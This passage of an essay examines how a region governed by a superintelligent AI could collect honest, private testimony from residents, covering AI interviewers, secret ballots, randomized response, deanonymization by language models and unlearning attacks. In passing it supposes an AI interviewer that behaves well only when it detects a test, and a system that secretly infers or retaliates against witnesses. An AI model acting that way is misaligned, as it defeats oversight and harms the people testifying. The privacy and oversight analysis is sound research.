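The 571 people in the final analysis rated the interviewer as polite, clear and impartial, and most felt it captured their views better than a standard survey did. They rated its compassion lower, though still above the middle of the scale. Yet many said they would prefer a standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typing seems to have tired them, since their replies got shorter after about ten exchanges. People who spoke used about twice as many words.

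These ratings come only from people who finished. Of the 1,039 people assigned to interviews, the researchers lost about a quarter because they couldn't match the records, and others dropped out, mostly when they had to use voice. It is also unclear how reliable a rating of "impartial" is, because people may not notice when they are being led skilfully.

In pilot tests, Wuttke and colleagues tried GPT-5 when OpenAI released it, using the same instructions. They found that it asked too many follow-ups and let the conversation drift, so they went back to the older GPT-4o for the text interviews. If the region used an AI interviewer and updated it in June, a change in residents' reports that summer might be due to the update. The model should therefore stay the same for as long as anyone wants to compare results.

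The instructions and software around a model also affect how often it asks leading questions. Ivey and colleagues tested five AI interviewers, all built on the same language model, on 450 people. Simulated interviews predicted how many leading questions each interviewer would ask real people, with a correlation of 0.98. An auditor could use such simulations to screen out bad interviewers before any witness meets them. But Ivey and colleagues left out hostile people and those with mental or physical impairments, and the region's prison and care homes would have many of both. A system that recognized the simulation could also behave well until the real interviews began.

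Their study also suggests that a transcript alone can miss participants' discomfort. One participant complained that the interviewer had asked the same question six times. Other interviewers made people uncomfortable with questions about topics such as discrimination, but the participants often pressed a report button or left a note afterwards instead of telling the interviewer. Witnesses in the region would need a similar way to complain to someone other than the interviewer.

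### When the party that learns also asks

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, has used Claude to interview people about AI. In December 2025 it introduced an interviewing tool, Anthropic Interviewer, and published what 1,250 professionals told the tool about using AI at work. *What 81,000 People Want from AI* followed in March 2026. Claude helps plan the interviews, conducts them and helps analyse the answers, and Anthropic can use the results to improve its products.

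A company can ask its customers what they want without any bad motive, and no human team could have held 81,000 conversations so cheaply. Anthropic also published the results under its own name, so readers know who was asking. But a person who finds Claude irritating has to say so to Claude, and may soften the complaint out of politeness. If Claude misunderstands a type of complaint, it may fail to follow it up in the interview and then overlook it again in the analysis, even if no one intends this.

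The regional system would be in the same position, but with much more at stake because its witnesses can't switch to another provider. The simplest remedy is to have one organization write the questions, another ask them, and a third code the answers, ideally without using the system or any model related to it. A later section covers how to compare AI interviewers with human ones.

### Words for new experiences

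So far, the witnesses have described familiar things such as pain and loneliness. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that don't fit human concepts well. He can't give direct examples, since any option he could describe would be one that humans can imagine. So he asks what it would be like if ants had made humans serve them. In one of his stories, the humans breed anteaters for the satisfaction of killing them near the ant colonies. The ants can't object to anteater farms because they can't understand what a farm is.

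In another story, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It decides that some would like to travel near the speed of light. Asking the ants is hopeless, and Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer.

Conitzer writes about how to instruct such an AI, but testimony raises a somewhat different problem. A resident doesn't need to understand a new treatment to know that she hates it, just as an ant could presumably suffer on a spaceship without understanding it. Her report covers only how her life feels, so we can't judge from it whether the treatment was a good idea overall. But the system may still need that information from her. Conitzer considers an AI that would need it too, because it understands the physical world far better than we do but has no access to what it is like to be human.

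Her difficulty would be finding the words. Suppose the system offers a treatment that changes how residents experience time in a way nobody has felt before. If the consent form calls the effect "deep calm", people will probably report deep calm. Someone who would have called it "being absent from my own afternoon" may never think of the phrase. Like the assistants in the last section, the form can give a person words before she has worked out what she thinks. A survey's answer options can do the same, even if every question is neutral.

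People have often coined their own words when existing ones didn't fit. The philosopher Miranda Fricker describes how women in Ithaca, New York, met in 1975 to discuss how men treated them at work. Until then they had called it flirting or had no name for it, and they settled on "sexual harassment". In 2020, patients who hadn't recovered from COVID-19 began using the name "long COVID" while many doctors still thought the disease was short. In both cases, the new words made it easier for others to recognize and report their own experience.

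The region could do this on purpose:

1. The first people to have a new experience describe it separately, in any way they like, before they read or hear anyone else's description.
2. They meet without the system, compare their descriptions and choose a set of words. They keep words that only one or two people want.
3. Other people who have had this treatment and a different one read the descriptions and say which treatment each is about. If they are right only half the time, the words don't convey much.
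4. The independent body publishes the list with its date, and new witnesses can add to it every year.
5. Interviewers ask for the witness's own words first and show the list afterwards.

The third step tests whether the words distinguish between the experiences, but it can't show that two people mean the same thing by "absent". One confident member may also persuade the rest of the group to use her favourite phrase, so the separate descriptions should stay on file. A larger weakness is that people build new words out of old ones, and a system that has run the schools for twenty years will have taught them many of the old ones.

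### A leading script and a neutral one

Suppose the care homes have replaced evening visits from staff with a talking companion device. An interviewer wants to know what evenings are now like for the residents. The two scripts below cover the same topics.

| Part of the interview | Leading script | Neutral script |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "We're finding out how the companion has improved people's evenings." | "I'd like to hear what your evenings are like. I don't work for the home." |
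| First question | "What do you enjoy most about it?" | "Think about yesterday, from supper until you went to sleep. What happened?" |
| Feelings | "A lot of residents feel calmer and less alone now. Do you?" | "What was that part like for you?" |
| Follow-up | After complaints only: "Could that be because it's still new?" | Once after every answer: "Can you tell me more about that?" |
| Rating | "From 5 for fine to 10 for wonderful, how are your evenings?" | "From 0 for as bad as an evening could be to 10 for as good as it could be, how was yesterday's? You can say you don't know." |
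| Change | "How much better is it than before?" | "Is anything different from last winter? If so, what?" |
| Summary | "So you're settled and happy with it. Is that right?" | "How would you put all that in one sentence?" |

The leading script steers the resident's answers without stating anything false, and an interviewer could read it kindly. The interviewer begins by telling her what the home hopes to hear. The question about feelings suggests two words, "calmer" and "alone", and includes the claim that other people agree. The follow-up gives a reason to discount complaints but not praise. The lowest rating she can give an evening is "fine". At the end, she only has to agree with a summary that somebody wrote before she came in.

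With the neutral script, the interviewer asks about one evening before asking for any judgment, and doesn't mention the companion. If the resident brings it up, we learn something about its place in her life. If she doesn't, the question about last winter gives her another chance. This is slower, and some interviews will produce nothing about the device. A resident who can't remember yesterday would need a shorter version about how she feels now.

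Writers are poor judges of their own neutrality, and Ivey and colleagues found only moderate agreement among three experienced researchers about which questions were leading. A cheap extra check is to show each script to 100 people who know nothing about the change and ask which answer they think its writer wanted. Some will assume that any care home wants good news, so comparing the results for the two scripts is more informative than either result alone. If 90 people guess "happy" for the first script and 55 for the second, the difference comes from the wording.

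## Keeping secret who said what

A tenant who thinks the housing office will read her answers may say her evenings are fine, even if the interviewer follows a neutral script. She needs to know that nobody who could punish or reward her can find out what she said. A secret ballot protects voters in the same way. A landlord can threaten to evict every tenant who votes against him, but he can't single them out if he doesn't know how each tenant voted.

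### Landlords and ballots in Chile

Before 1958, each party in Chile issued its own ballot papers. Voters had to ask for the paper of the party they wanted, so it was fairly easy to tell how they voted. Many farm workers were inquilinos, permanent workers who lived on a landlord's estate and were usually better off there than elsewhere. The landlord could threaten to expel them, and on election day he went to vote with all his employees. A law of May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot that listed every party.

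In *Land and Power* (2006; journal version 2008), Baland and Robinson compared parliamentary elections in 246 municipalities before and after the reform. Between 1957 and 1965, the vote share of the right-wing parties, which the landlords favoured, fell by 30.3 percentage points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median and by 16.2 points in the rest. The right was losing support everywhere, so the difference of 14.1 points is a better estimate of the effect of secrecy. In 1957, municipalities with more inquilinos voted more heavily for the right, but by 1965 this link had disappeared.

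Baland and Robinson had voting data only for municipalities, not for individuals, and they had to make assumptions about how many inquilinos were registered. The reformist Christian Democrats became popular with rural voters in the 1960s. If the party gained most where there were many inquilinos, some of the 14.1 points may be due to its growing popularity.

A later study by the same economists, quoted in *Land and Politics*, found that the reform lowered land prices by about 26% in areas where these ties between landlords and workers were common, which suggests that control over votes had been worth money. Secrecy could similarly reduce the regional system's incentive to influence tenants, since power over a tenant's flat would no longer get it a better report from her. Secrecy would not address views that the system had shaped before she testified, which a later section discusses.

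### Why witnesses shouldn't be able to waive secrecy

Suppose witnesses can choose whether to keep their answers secret, and 70% of them are satisfied. Nine in ten of the satisfied witnesses show their answers to the housing office, and none of the dissatisfied ones do. Among those who keep their answers secret, the dissatisfied share is:

30/(30 + 7) = 81%

If secrecy is optional, the office can treat a request for it as a complaint. Every satisfied witness who shows her answers adds a little to the suspicion of those who don't, so secrecy has to be compulsory. A witness can still tell anyone what she said, but she must have no way to prove it.

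Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994), in *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, pointed out that the electronic voting schemes of the time failed this test. They let people verify the election, but they also gave each voter a kind of receipt that she could use to prove to others how she had voted, which made it practical to buy votes or coerce voters. In a receipt-free scheme, a voter can't prove how she voted even if she wants to. For a witness, a receipt might be a photograph of her completed form or a recording on a phone in her pocket, and taking testimony in a room without devices prevents both.

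Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, showed that someone with power over a voter can coerce her even when a voting scheme is receipt-free. He can order her not to vote, make her submit a random choice, or demand her secret voting key and vote in her place. They call a scheme coercion-resistant if he can't tell whether she obeyed him. Coercion-resistance includes receipt-freeness and also protects against these other orders.

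Their own scheme lets voters hand over fake keys:

1. At registration, each voter privately receives a secret code. The registrar publishes the voters' names, each with an encrypted copy of that person's code.
2. To vote, she posts her encrypted choice and encrypted code on a public board, through a channel that hides who sent them.
3. If someone demands her code, she gives him one she has made up. He can post a vote with it and has no way to tell that it is fake.
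4. She votes with her real code when he isn't watching.
5. The officials shuffle the ballots and check the codes against the list while both are still encrypted. They discard any ballot with a fake code, without learning who cast which ballot.

The same trick would help with the digital credentials from an earlier section, which owners could sell or hand over. The officials' work grows with the square of the number of voters, so the scheme suits only small elections. But a panel of 2,000 witnesses would need about four million comparisons, which a computer can do easily.

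But the scheme relies on honest registration and an anonymous channel. In a region where the system runs the networks, it may be impossible to send anything anonymously, so a conversation in a closed room seems safer. A husband could still order his wife to say nothing in that room, but if the record of who gave answers is also secret, he can't check whether she obeyed. A later section covers what silence can reveal.

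### Testimony from prisoners

The US National Inmate Survey asks prisoners whether other inmates or staff have sexually abused them. To protect the prisoners, the Bureau of Justice Statistics has an interviewer ask about their background for about two minutes, then has them answer the remaining questions alone, using a touchscreen and headphones (Field, Lauger and Kottke-Weaver, 2025, *Sexual Victimization in Prisons Reported by Inmates, 2023–24*).

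The survey randomly gives 5% of participants a different questionnaire, on subjects such as visitors and childhood. Staff, interviewers and other inmates can't tell at the time which one a prisoner has received. This provides some cover, but a guard who assumes a prisoner received the main questionnaire will be right 95% of the time. Giving the other questionnaire to half of the participants would provide more cover but lose nearly half the data on abuse. Making both interviews equally long would also be wise. If each report of abuse led to ten minutes of extra questions, a guard who timed the interviews could guess who had made one.

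In a 2023–24 survey, 4.1% of prisoners reported abuse. Nobody knows how many others kept quiet about it, and 39.6% of those eligible refused to take part. Prison authorities can also prevent testimony altogether, as Tennessee's did by refusing to allow the survey in four prisons.

Because the survey is anonymous, nobody can investigate an individual report or help the person who made it. Inspectors can still use the totals to decide where to look. At Bedford Hills, a women's prison in New York, 18.6% of respondents reported abuse, compared with 5.4% across women's prisons.

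The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, requires countries that join it to let independent inspectors visit places of detention, choose whom to interview and talk to them privately. It also forbids officials to punish anyone for what they tell the inspectors, whether true or false. If the ban protected only true statements, a prison governor could accuse a prisoner of lying and then punish him.

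These interviews can lead to help for a particular person, but the guards may see who went into the room. The prisoner then has to rely on the ban on reprisals, which is hard to enforce when the reprisal is subtle. If the regional system let a tenant's repair slip from the third week to the ninth, nobody could easily prove that her testimony was the reason. The panel would do better to rely on secrecy and keep the ban as a backup. Inspectors could run a separate complaints service for people who want action on their own case.

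### Adding chance to each answer

In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method that protects people even if someone sees their answers. Suppose an interviewer asks, "Have staff frightened you in the past month?" Before answering, the witness spins a pointer that only she can see. She answers truthfully if it lands in a marked three quarters of the dial and gives the opposite answer if it lands in the remaining quarter. The interviewer hears "yes" or "no" but doesn't know whether the answer is true.

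If π is the true share of frightened people, the expected share of "yes" answers is:

0.75π + 0.25(1 - π) = 0.25 + 0.5π

If 40% of witnesses say yes, the estimate of π, the share who are frightened, is 30%. A witness's answer doesn't show for certain whether they are frightened, but it does change the probability. Of every 100 witnesses, 30 are frightened, and 22.5 of them say yes, as do 17.5 of the 70 who aren't. So a "yes" raises the probability that a particular witness is frightened from 30% to 22.5/40, or about 56%, and a "no" lowers it to 12.5%.

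The random answers also make the estimate less precise. With 2,000 witnesses, its standard error, or typical chance error, is 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 if everyone answered directly and honestly. Reducing it to 1.0 would take about 9,100 witnesses. For the panel's 200 prisoners, the standard error would be 6.9 points instead of 3.2.

The protection may not be enough for a frightened witness. If she follows the rules, she has a 75% chance of saying yes, while a witness who isn't frightened has a 25% chance. A ruthless manager might punish everyone who says yes, even though 44% of them had nothing to report, so she has a reason to say no whatever the pointer shows. If one witness in ten did this, the share of "yes" answers would fall from 40% to 36%, and the estimated share of frightened witnesses would fall from 30% to 22%. Randomized response makes more sense as a way to limit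 the damage from a leak than as a substitute for secrecy. The pointer should be a physical one, because whoever controlled an app could record every spin.

### What repeated questions give away

If the interviewer asks the same question several times and the witness spins the spinner again before each answer, the protection wears off. Frightened people are three times as likely as others to say yes, so each "yes" triples the odds that the witness is frightened.

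| "Yes" answers in a row | Chance that this witness is frightened |
|---|---|
| None yet | 30% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 97% |

Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a way to count this loss. Here, it limits how much more likely any set of answers can be for a frightened person than for someone who isn't, or the other way round:

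P(answers | frightened) ≤ e^ε × P(answers | not frightened)

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. For one spin, the ratio is at most 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. Each new answer adds its own ε to the total. After three answers the total is about 3.3, or a ratio of 27. Questions on related subjects also reduce privacy, because someone who is frightened of staff will probably also say that she dreads the evenings.

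A designer can set a total allowance for each witness and stop asking questions when it runs out, but it runs out quickly. If ten questions share a total of 1.1, each gets 0.11, and the pointer can land on "answer truthfully" only about 53% of the time. With 2,000 witnesses, the standard error is then about 20 percentage points, which makes the answers almost useless.

Collecting true answers and adding random error only to the published totals loses far less accuracy. For one question with the same ε of 1.1, the added error would typically be less than 0.1 points. But this protects people only from readers of the totals. Whoever holds the true answers can leak them, and a superintelligent system might be able to steal them. The independent body could keep the answers on paper and destroy them after the count, though this would make the count harder to audit.

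### How much do people hide?

A list experiment estimates how many people hide their views without identifying any of them. To study support for Vladimir Putin, researchers can show half the participants a list of three politicians and the other half the same list with Putin added. Each participant says only how many of the listed politicians they support. If the averages are 1.2 and 2.0, the difference of 0.8 implies that 80% support Putin.

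The political scientist Timothy Frye and colleagues ran a series of these experiments in Russia in early 2015. They estimated Putin's support at about 80%, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that most of it was real. But even a small gap can mean that a large share of non-supporters are hiding their views. If 88% of people say they support a leader and only 80% do, two in five non-supporters are hiding it.

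Researchers disagree about how far to trust the method. People who support everyone on the list or nobody may still lie, because their true count would reveal their view of each person. People may also undercount on longer lists, which would make support look lower than it is. Frye and colleagues tested for this using items that people had no reason to hide and found signs of a small undercount. In 2023, they again warned against using such experiments to measure popularity under authoritarian governments.

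List experiments are imprecise too. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a gap of 8 points could be chance. In the region, the independent body could use a list experiment to check whether witnesses trust its promise of secrecy. A gap of 20 points between the list estimate and the answers to a direct question would strongly suggest that they don't.

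### Words that identify the writer

These methods protect short, fixed answers, but a witness who describes her winter in her own words may identify herself. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes from their model for a related reason. A coercer could order a voter to write in a random string of letters and then look for it in the published results. Similarly, a husband could tell his wife to call her evenings "calm as a Tuesday in March" and, if the testimony becomes public, look for the phrase to check that she obeyed.

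A witness's usual style can also identify her. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave language models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had been public. It also found the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

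The models did well only with people whose writing they had probably seen in training. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by unknown writers. Most residents have published nothing, but the regional system may still be able to recognize their writing, because it runs the schools and the housing office and so has their essays and years of their complaints.

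Access to people's earlier writing can make it much easier to identify who wrote a text. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), an AI agent listed 20 people who might have written a given news article. The true author was on the list 1.2% of the time when the agent relied on web search and its own knowledge, and 78.1% of the time when it had a database of possible authors' earlier articles. The agent still had to pick the author from the 20, and journalists' usual topics probably helped it as much as their style.

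The facts in a report can be as revealing as its style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists from their interviews with Anthropic Interviewer, the tool described in the last section. They believe their agent correctly named nine, although they could check the matches only by hand. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) examined all 1,250 published interviews and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. That rate is low, but they could compare the interviews only with public information.

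The risk grows with the detail a person gives. Lermen and colleagues also tried to match people's comments in one Reddit film forum with their comments in others. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, their method correctly matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A care-home resident who talks for an hour may mention her hip operation, her son in Canada and her budgie, and she may be the only resident who fits all three.

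Deleting names and places isn't enough to hide who is speaking. Wen and Li created 822 artificial interviews based on real people. They took a sample of the interviews whose subjects AI models could identify, and masked the names of people, places and organizations. At least one model could still identify the subject in 85.3% of the sample. Replacing identifying details with false ones halved the models' average accuracy, though some models treated the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

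Instructing the models to respect privacy reduced their average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search. A system could likewise keep a promise never to name a witness and still have identified her.

Rewriting can disguise a person's style. Zhang and Zhang used an AI model to change the features of a text that had revealed its author, and report that this made authors harder to identify. Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting helped only partially. AI rewriting also risks making an angry resident sound calm, as the experiments on writing assistants showed.

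### What the system should receive

It seems safest to assume that the system can identify the author of any full transcript it sees. The independent body therefore has to remove detail before the system sees a transcript, and each way of doing so loses something different.

| What the system receives | What is lost | How it could still expose a witness |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Tone of voice | Through style, personal facts or a phrase that somebody told her to use |
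| Summary by a human | Her own words, and whatever the summarizer misunderstood or found unimportant | Through unusual facts that the summarizer kept |
| Her closed answers | Reasons, and anything nobody asked about | Through an unusual combination of answers |
| Totals for a group | Who had which combination of problems, and most rare experiences | Through small groups, or comparisons between successive totals |

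Even closed answers can identify a witness. Five ratings from 0 to 10 can form 161,051 combinations, so many of the 2,000 witnesses will have one that nobody else has. A husband could order his wife to answer 7, 3, 8, 2 and 9, then look for that row in the published data. Publishing separate totals for each question prevents this, but it also hides whether the lonely residents are the same ones who are in pain.

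Totals can also reveal individual answers. Suppose the ten residents of a ward give an average rating of 5.6. One of them leaves, and the other nine, whose answers haven't changed, now average 6.0. The first ten ratings add up to 56 and the remaining nine to 54, so the resident who left must have given a 2. The National Inmate Survey guards against some of these risks by withholding figures for any prison with fewer than six completed surveys. It also withholds them if only one or two prisoners report abuse and fewer than two have completed the alternative questionnaire.

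A whole group can be punished for its combined answers even when each person's answer is perfectly anonymous. A landlord who knows that a village of 30 people voted against him can evict all 30, and the system could neglect an entire prison wing that gives it low ratings. Combining the results of several wings makes retaliation harder, but it also makes it harder to find a wing with a cruel guard, so inspectors should see the separate figures even if the system doesn't.

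Human summaries can include reasons that totals leave out. A summarizer could combine similar accounts and report, for example, that many residents find the evenings longer since staff stopped visiting. To protect individuals, the independent body might pass on only themes that at least ten of the 2,000 witnesses had raised. But ten witnesses represent 50,000 people in a region of ten million. If a new treatment left 20,000 residents feeling absent from their own lives, only about four of them would be on the panel, too few for the body to pass their theme on to the system.

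The people who read the full transcripts could still notice that the four accounts were alike. The independent body could then draw another 500 witnesses from everyone who has had the treatment and ask them about it. If enough of them described the same thing, the system could receive that finding without seeing any of the original four accounts.

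## Letting people withhold, retract or revise a report

A witness may not want to talk about her marriage, even when her answers are secret. She may also regret an answer a week later, or decide that she worded it wrongly. She therefore needs separate rights to leave a question unanswered, to withdraw an answer, and to replace one.

The right not to answer follows from consent, since nobody should have to describe their feelings to a stranger just because a lottery picked them. The right to withdraw protects people who agreed before they knew how the interview would go or what the system would do with it. The right to replace an answer matters because people may come to understand an experience differently. A woman who reported a contented year may realize, after leaving her partner, that she had been frightened for most of it.

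The rights to withhold, retract and revise a report can all help people escape pressure, but they affect the results differently. Suppose a husband makes his wife rate her life an 8 when it feels like a 3 to her. If she retracts the report, the false 8 is removed, but the 3 isn't recorded unless she submits a new rating.

The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for medical research, recognizes the rights to withhold and retract by letting people refuse to take part in a study or withdraw at any time without reprisal. Article 7 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, similarly requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. For example, a tenant who consented by nodding at her kitchen table shouldn't have to fill in a six-page form to withdraw. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful.

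Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data deleted in some circumstances. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report from the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, lists six grounds for deletion and five exceptions. One exception covers official tasks in the public interest, and another covers research and statistics that deletion would seriously impair. The regional system could probably claim both, so a designer who wants witnesses to have a dependable right to deletion should promise more than the GDPR requires.

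### What people can infer from silence

A right not to answer is of little use if everyone assumes the worst about people who use it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 how buyers can come to assume the worst about sellers who could prove the quality of their goods but don't.

The same argument applies to tenants who can show the housing office their ratings or keep them private. Suppose each rating from 0 to 10 is equally common, and the office treats tenants better the more satisfied it thinks they are.

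1. At first, the office assumes that a silent tenant is average, which means a 5. Everyone with a 6 or more gains by showing it.
2. The silent tenants now have ratings from 0 to 5, with an average of 2.5, so those with a 3, 4 or 5 show theirs.
3. The remaining ratings of 0, 1 and 2 average 1, so tenants with a 2 show theirs.
4. The average falls to 0.5, and tenants with a 1 also speak up.
5. Only tenants with a 0 are still silent, and the office can work out their rating.

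Economists call this unravelling. Nobody ordered the tenants to reveal anything, yet they have all lost their privacy. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, applied the argument to personal information more broadly. People with clean medical records and good credit scores will want to show them in return for better treatment. Others may then have to reveal their records too, because people will draw unfavourable conclusions about them if they don't.

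Unravelling depends on several conditions, and a designer can try to break them:

- People can prove what their answer was. If they can't, everyone can claim a 10 and the claim is worthless. The last section's rule against receipts therefore helps people who stay silent as well as those who speak.
- Proving it costs little. If showing a rating is as unpleasant as losing 2 points, the process stops when the silent tenants have ratings from 0 to 4. Their average is 2, so even those with a 4 gain nothing by coming forward.
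- Everyone agrees on which answers are good. If some tenants think a low rating will get them a faster repair, the office can't tell why someone is silent.
- The audience draws the right conclusion. A busy housing officer might not, but a superintelligent system would.
- The audience knows that the silent person could have answered. This is the easiest condition for the independent body to change, because it can prevent some witnesses from answering.

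### How a right to silence helps people who speak

In *The right to silence helps the innocent*, Seidmann and Stein (2000) argue that the right to silence in criminal cases protects innocent suspects who speak, as well as guilty ones. Some innocent suspects tell the truth but have no evidence to support it. If silence looked like a confession, guilty suspects would tell similar stories, and a jury that couldn't tell them apart would discount them all. When guilty suspects can safely say nothing, fewer of them lie, and the remaining stories are more believable.

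Suppose 60 of 100 tenants truly rate their lives at 8, while the other 40 are miserable but afraid to admit it. If silence is dangerous, all 100 report 8, and 60% of those reports are true. If 30 of the frightened tenants feel safe enough to decline to answer, 86% of the remaining reports are true (60 of 70).

Critics object that roughly 80 to 90% of suspects talk to the police even though they could stay silent. Under Seidmann and Stein's theory, these suspects would have to be irrational. In *The Effects of a Right to Silence*, Seidmann (2005) formally models suspects who don't know what other witnesses have said. In this model, a right to silence can reduce wrongful convictions of truthful suspects without changing how often people confess. He reports that the best available data are consistent with the model.

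*The Miranda Right to Silence in Criminal Trial* (2005) presents another model, with a more discouraging result for the region. In this model, the right changes how often defendants stay silent only if they are completely confident that the court will respect it. Otherwise, guilty defendants keep claiming to be innocent. Similarly, if frightened tenants only half believe a promise, they might all keep saying 8.

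A judge can tell a jury to ignore a defendant's silence. The same instruction would do little to restrain a dishonest system, which could draw conclusions from a person's silence and hide them. It is safer to ensure that the silence could plausibly have an innocent explanation.

### Leaving some answers blank at random

The independent body could do this with a box of cards. In the closed interview room, each witness draws a card and looks at it privately. One card in ten is marked "blank", and a witness who draws it tells the interviewer to leave her answers blank. Any other witness who doesn't want to answer can say the same. In either case, the interviewer fills the usual time with harmless questions, so nobody outside can tell which interviews were blank.

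Suppose the cards block 200 of 2,000 witnesses from answering, and 5% of the other 1,800, or 90 witnesses, decline to answer. Only 90 of the 290 blanks, or 31%, are then by choice.

If 60% of the people who decline are suffering, compared with 20% of those blocked at random, the share of blanks that come from someone suffering is:

(90 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.2)/290 = 32%

Without the cards, 60% of the people who left a blank would have been suffering. An observer can still learn something from a blank, because only about 18% of the people who answered are suffering. The cards would have to block about 31% of witnesses to bring the share of suffering people among the blanks down to 24%.

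Blocking one witness in ten increases the standard error by only about 5%, while blocking 31% would increase it by about 20%. Unlike refusals, blocking doesn't bias the results, because the cards have nothing to do with how people feel.

The cover is weakest where people are most afraid. In a prison wing where half of the unblocked witnesses decline, 82% of blank reports would be by choice. The cover also weakens if witnesses draw a new card every round, since only one in 100 would be blocked twice in a row. Each witness should therefore draw one card and keep it for her whole time on the panel.

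The cards must also stay in the room, to prevent another case of unravelling. If witnesses could take them home, a tenant who had drawn a blank card could show it to her landlord. He would then know that a tenant who hadn't answered and had no card to show had chosen not to answer.

### How deleting a report can reveal it

A retraction can draw attention to what a witness wanted to remove. The last section showed that comparing a ward's average ratings before and after a resident leaves can reveal her answer. Similar comparisons work on machine-learning models, including ones much more complicated than a simple average.

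Deleting someone's data doesn't remove its influence on a model that has already learned from it. Removing that influence is called machine unlearning. The most thorough method, exact unlearning, is to retrain the model from scratch without the deleted data. But anyone who can use the model both before and after the deletion can look for differences. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) calls this kind of attack deletion inference, in which someone tries to distinguish a deleted record from one that wasn't deleted.

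Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested an attack that works as follows:

1. The attacker has a record and wants to know whether somebody deleted it. He asks the old and new models to classify it, and notes how confident each is in each possible answer.
2. He trains his own imitation models on similar data, deletes known records from them, and observes how their answers change.
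3. He trains a program to recognize these changes, and uses it to judge whether the record was deleted from the real model.

Chen and colleagues measured the attack's success by the AUC, roughly the chance that it ranks a deleted record above one that was never in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. In one case, an ordinary attack on the original model did little better than guessing, but comparing the model before and after the deletion gave an AUC of 0.89. In another, the AUC was 0.972 when the researchers deleted one record and 0.842 when they deleted 0.2% of the data at once.

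This attacker must already have the record. A husband who ordered his wife to give particular answers would have it, and could check whether she later withdrew them.

Other attackers can recover the record itself. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, studied linear regression, a simple model that predicts an outcome by adding up a person's traits, each multiplied by a weight. Write β₊ for the weights before the deletion, β₋ for the weights afterwards, and x for the deleted person's traits. Then:

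C(β₊ - β₋) = αx

C is a table describing how traits vary together in the training data, and α is an unknown number. The attacker estimates C from public data about similar people and multiplies it by the change in the weights. This gives the person's traits in the right proportions. One entry in x is always 1, so the attacker can then scale the result to find the actual values. Bertran and colleagues call the attack near-perfect, although the models they attacked had been retrained from scratch.

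Deleting text from a model can also make that text easier to extract if an attacker has the model from both before and after the deletion. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with a tenth of their data removed, and gave an attacker the first half of each deleted passage. In one test, the attacker reproduced the rest exactly in 10.1% of cases using only the old model, 0.4% using only the new one, and 22.4% using both. The gain from using both was much smaller for a model that had memorized more of the text to begin with, where the success rate rose from 38.4% to 43.8%.

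Retraining is expensive, so developers often use quicker methods that adjust the existing model, but these may leave the information in place. According to *Leak@k* (2025), almost all existing methods fail to make language models truly forget. The models seem to have forgotten if you look only at their most likely answer, but the deleted information comes back when you ask for several answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that further training on harmless data can also bring it back. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) shows that simple programs can often tell from a model's answers that someone has tried to delete information from it.

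Deletions may also expose people whose data remain in the model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that deletions can make these people easier to identify. Chen and colleagues had earlier found a small effect of this kind.

Differential privacy made Chen and colleagues' attack no more accurate than guessing, but it also makes a model less accurate. It would be simpler never to train the system on individual reports. If the system receives only totals and common themes, a retraction doesn't require unlearning, though the independent body still has to avoid publishing totals that reveal who withdrew.

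### Hiding who has retracted

One option is to batch deletions, for example by collecting requests for three months and carrying them out together. This makes each person harder to pick out, as the fall from 0.972 to 0.842 shows, but the protection is modest. It may be weaker for text, since Wu and colleagues found that the number of deleted passages made little difference to their attack. Batching also delays deletion, which matters if a witness fears that someone will find her report.

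The independent body could instead add dummy retractions, deletions that no witness asked for. Minaei, Mouli and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Deletions for Protecting Withdrawn Posts on Social Platforms*, tested this on Twitter. Their imagined attacker searches deleted posts for ones that could embarrass the writer. The attacker's F-score, which combines how many damaging posts he finds with how often he is right, fell from 75% to 42% when the researchers deleted two harmless volunteered posts for each damaging one.

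Minaei and colleagues think it is extremely hard, if not impossible, to protect people from a stalker who watches them closely, because he already knows which posts would embarrass them. A suspicious husband or a system with detailed files would have the same advantage. Dummy retractions also waste testimony. If 40 witnesses retracted and the body added two dummies for each, it would lose 120 of 2,000 reports.

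A related method, proposed by Minaei, Mondal and colleagues (2017) in *Forgetting the Forgotten with Lethe*, hides ordinary posts at random and restores them later, so an observer can't be sure that a missing post has been deleted. In their simulations, posts were visible 95% of the time, and an observer who assumed that any post missing for 90 days had been deleted would have been right less than 20% of the time. This method suits a public archive better than a panel whose reports should stay private anyway.

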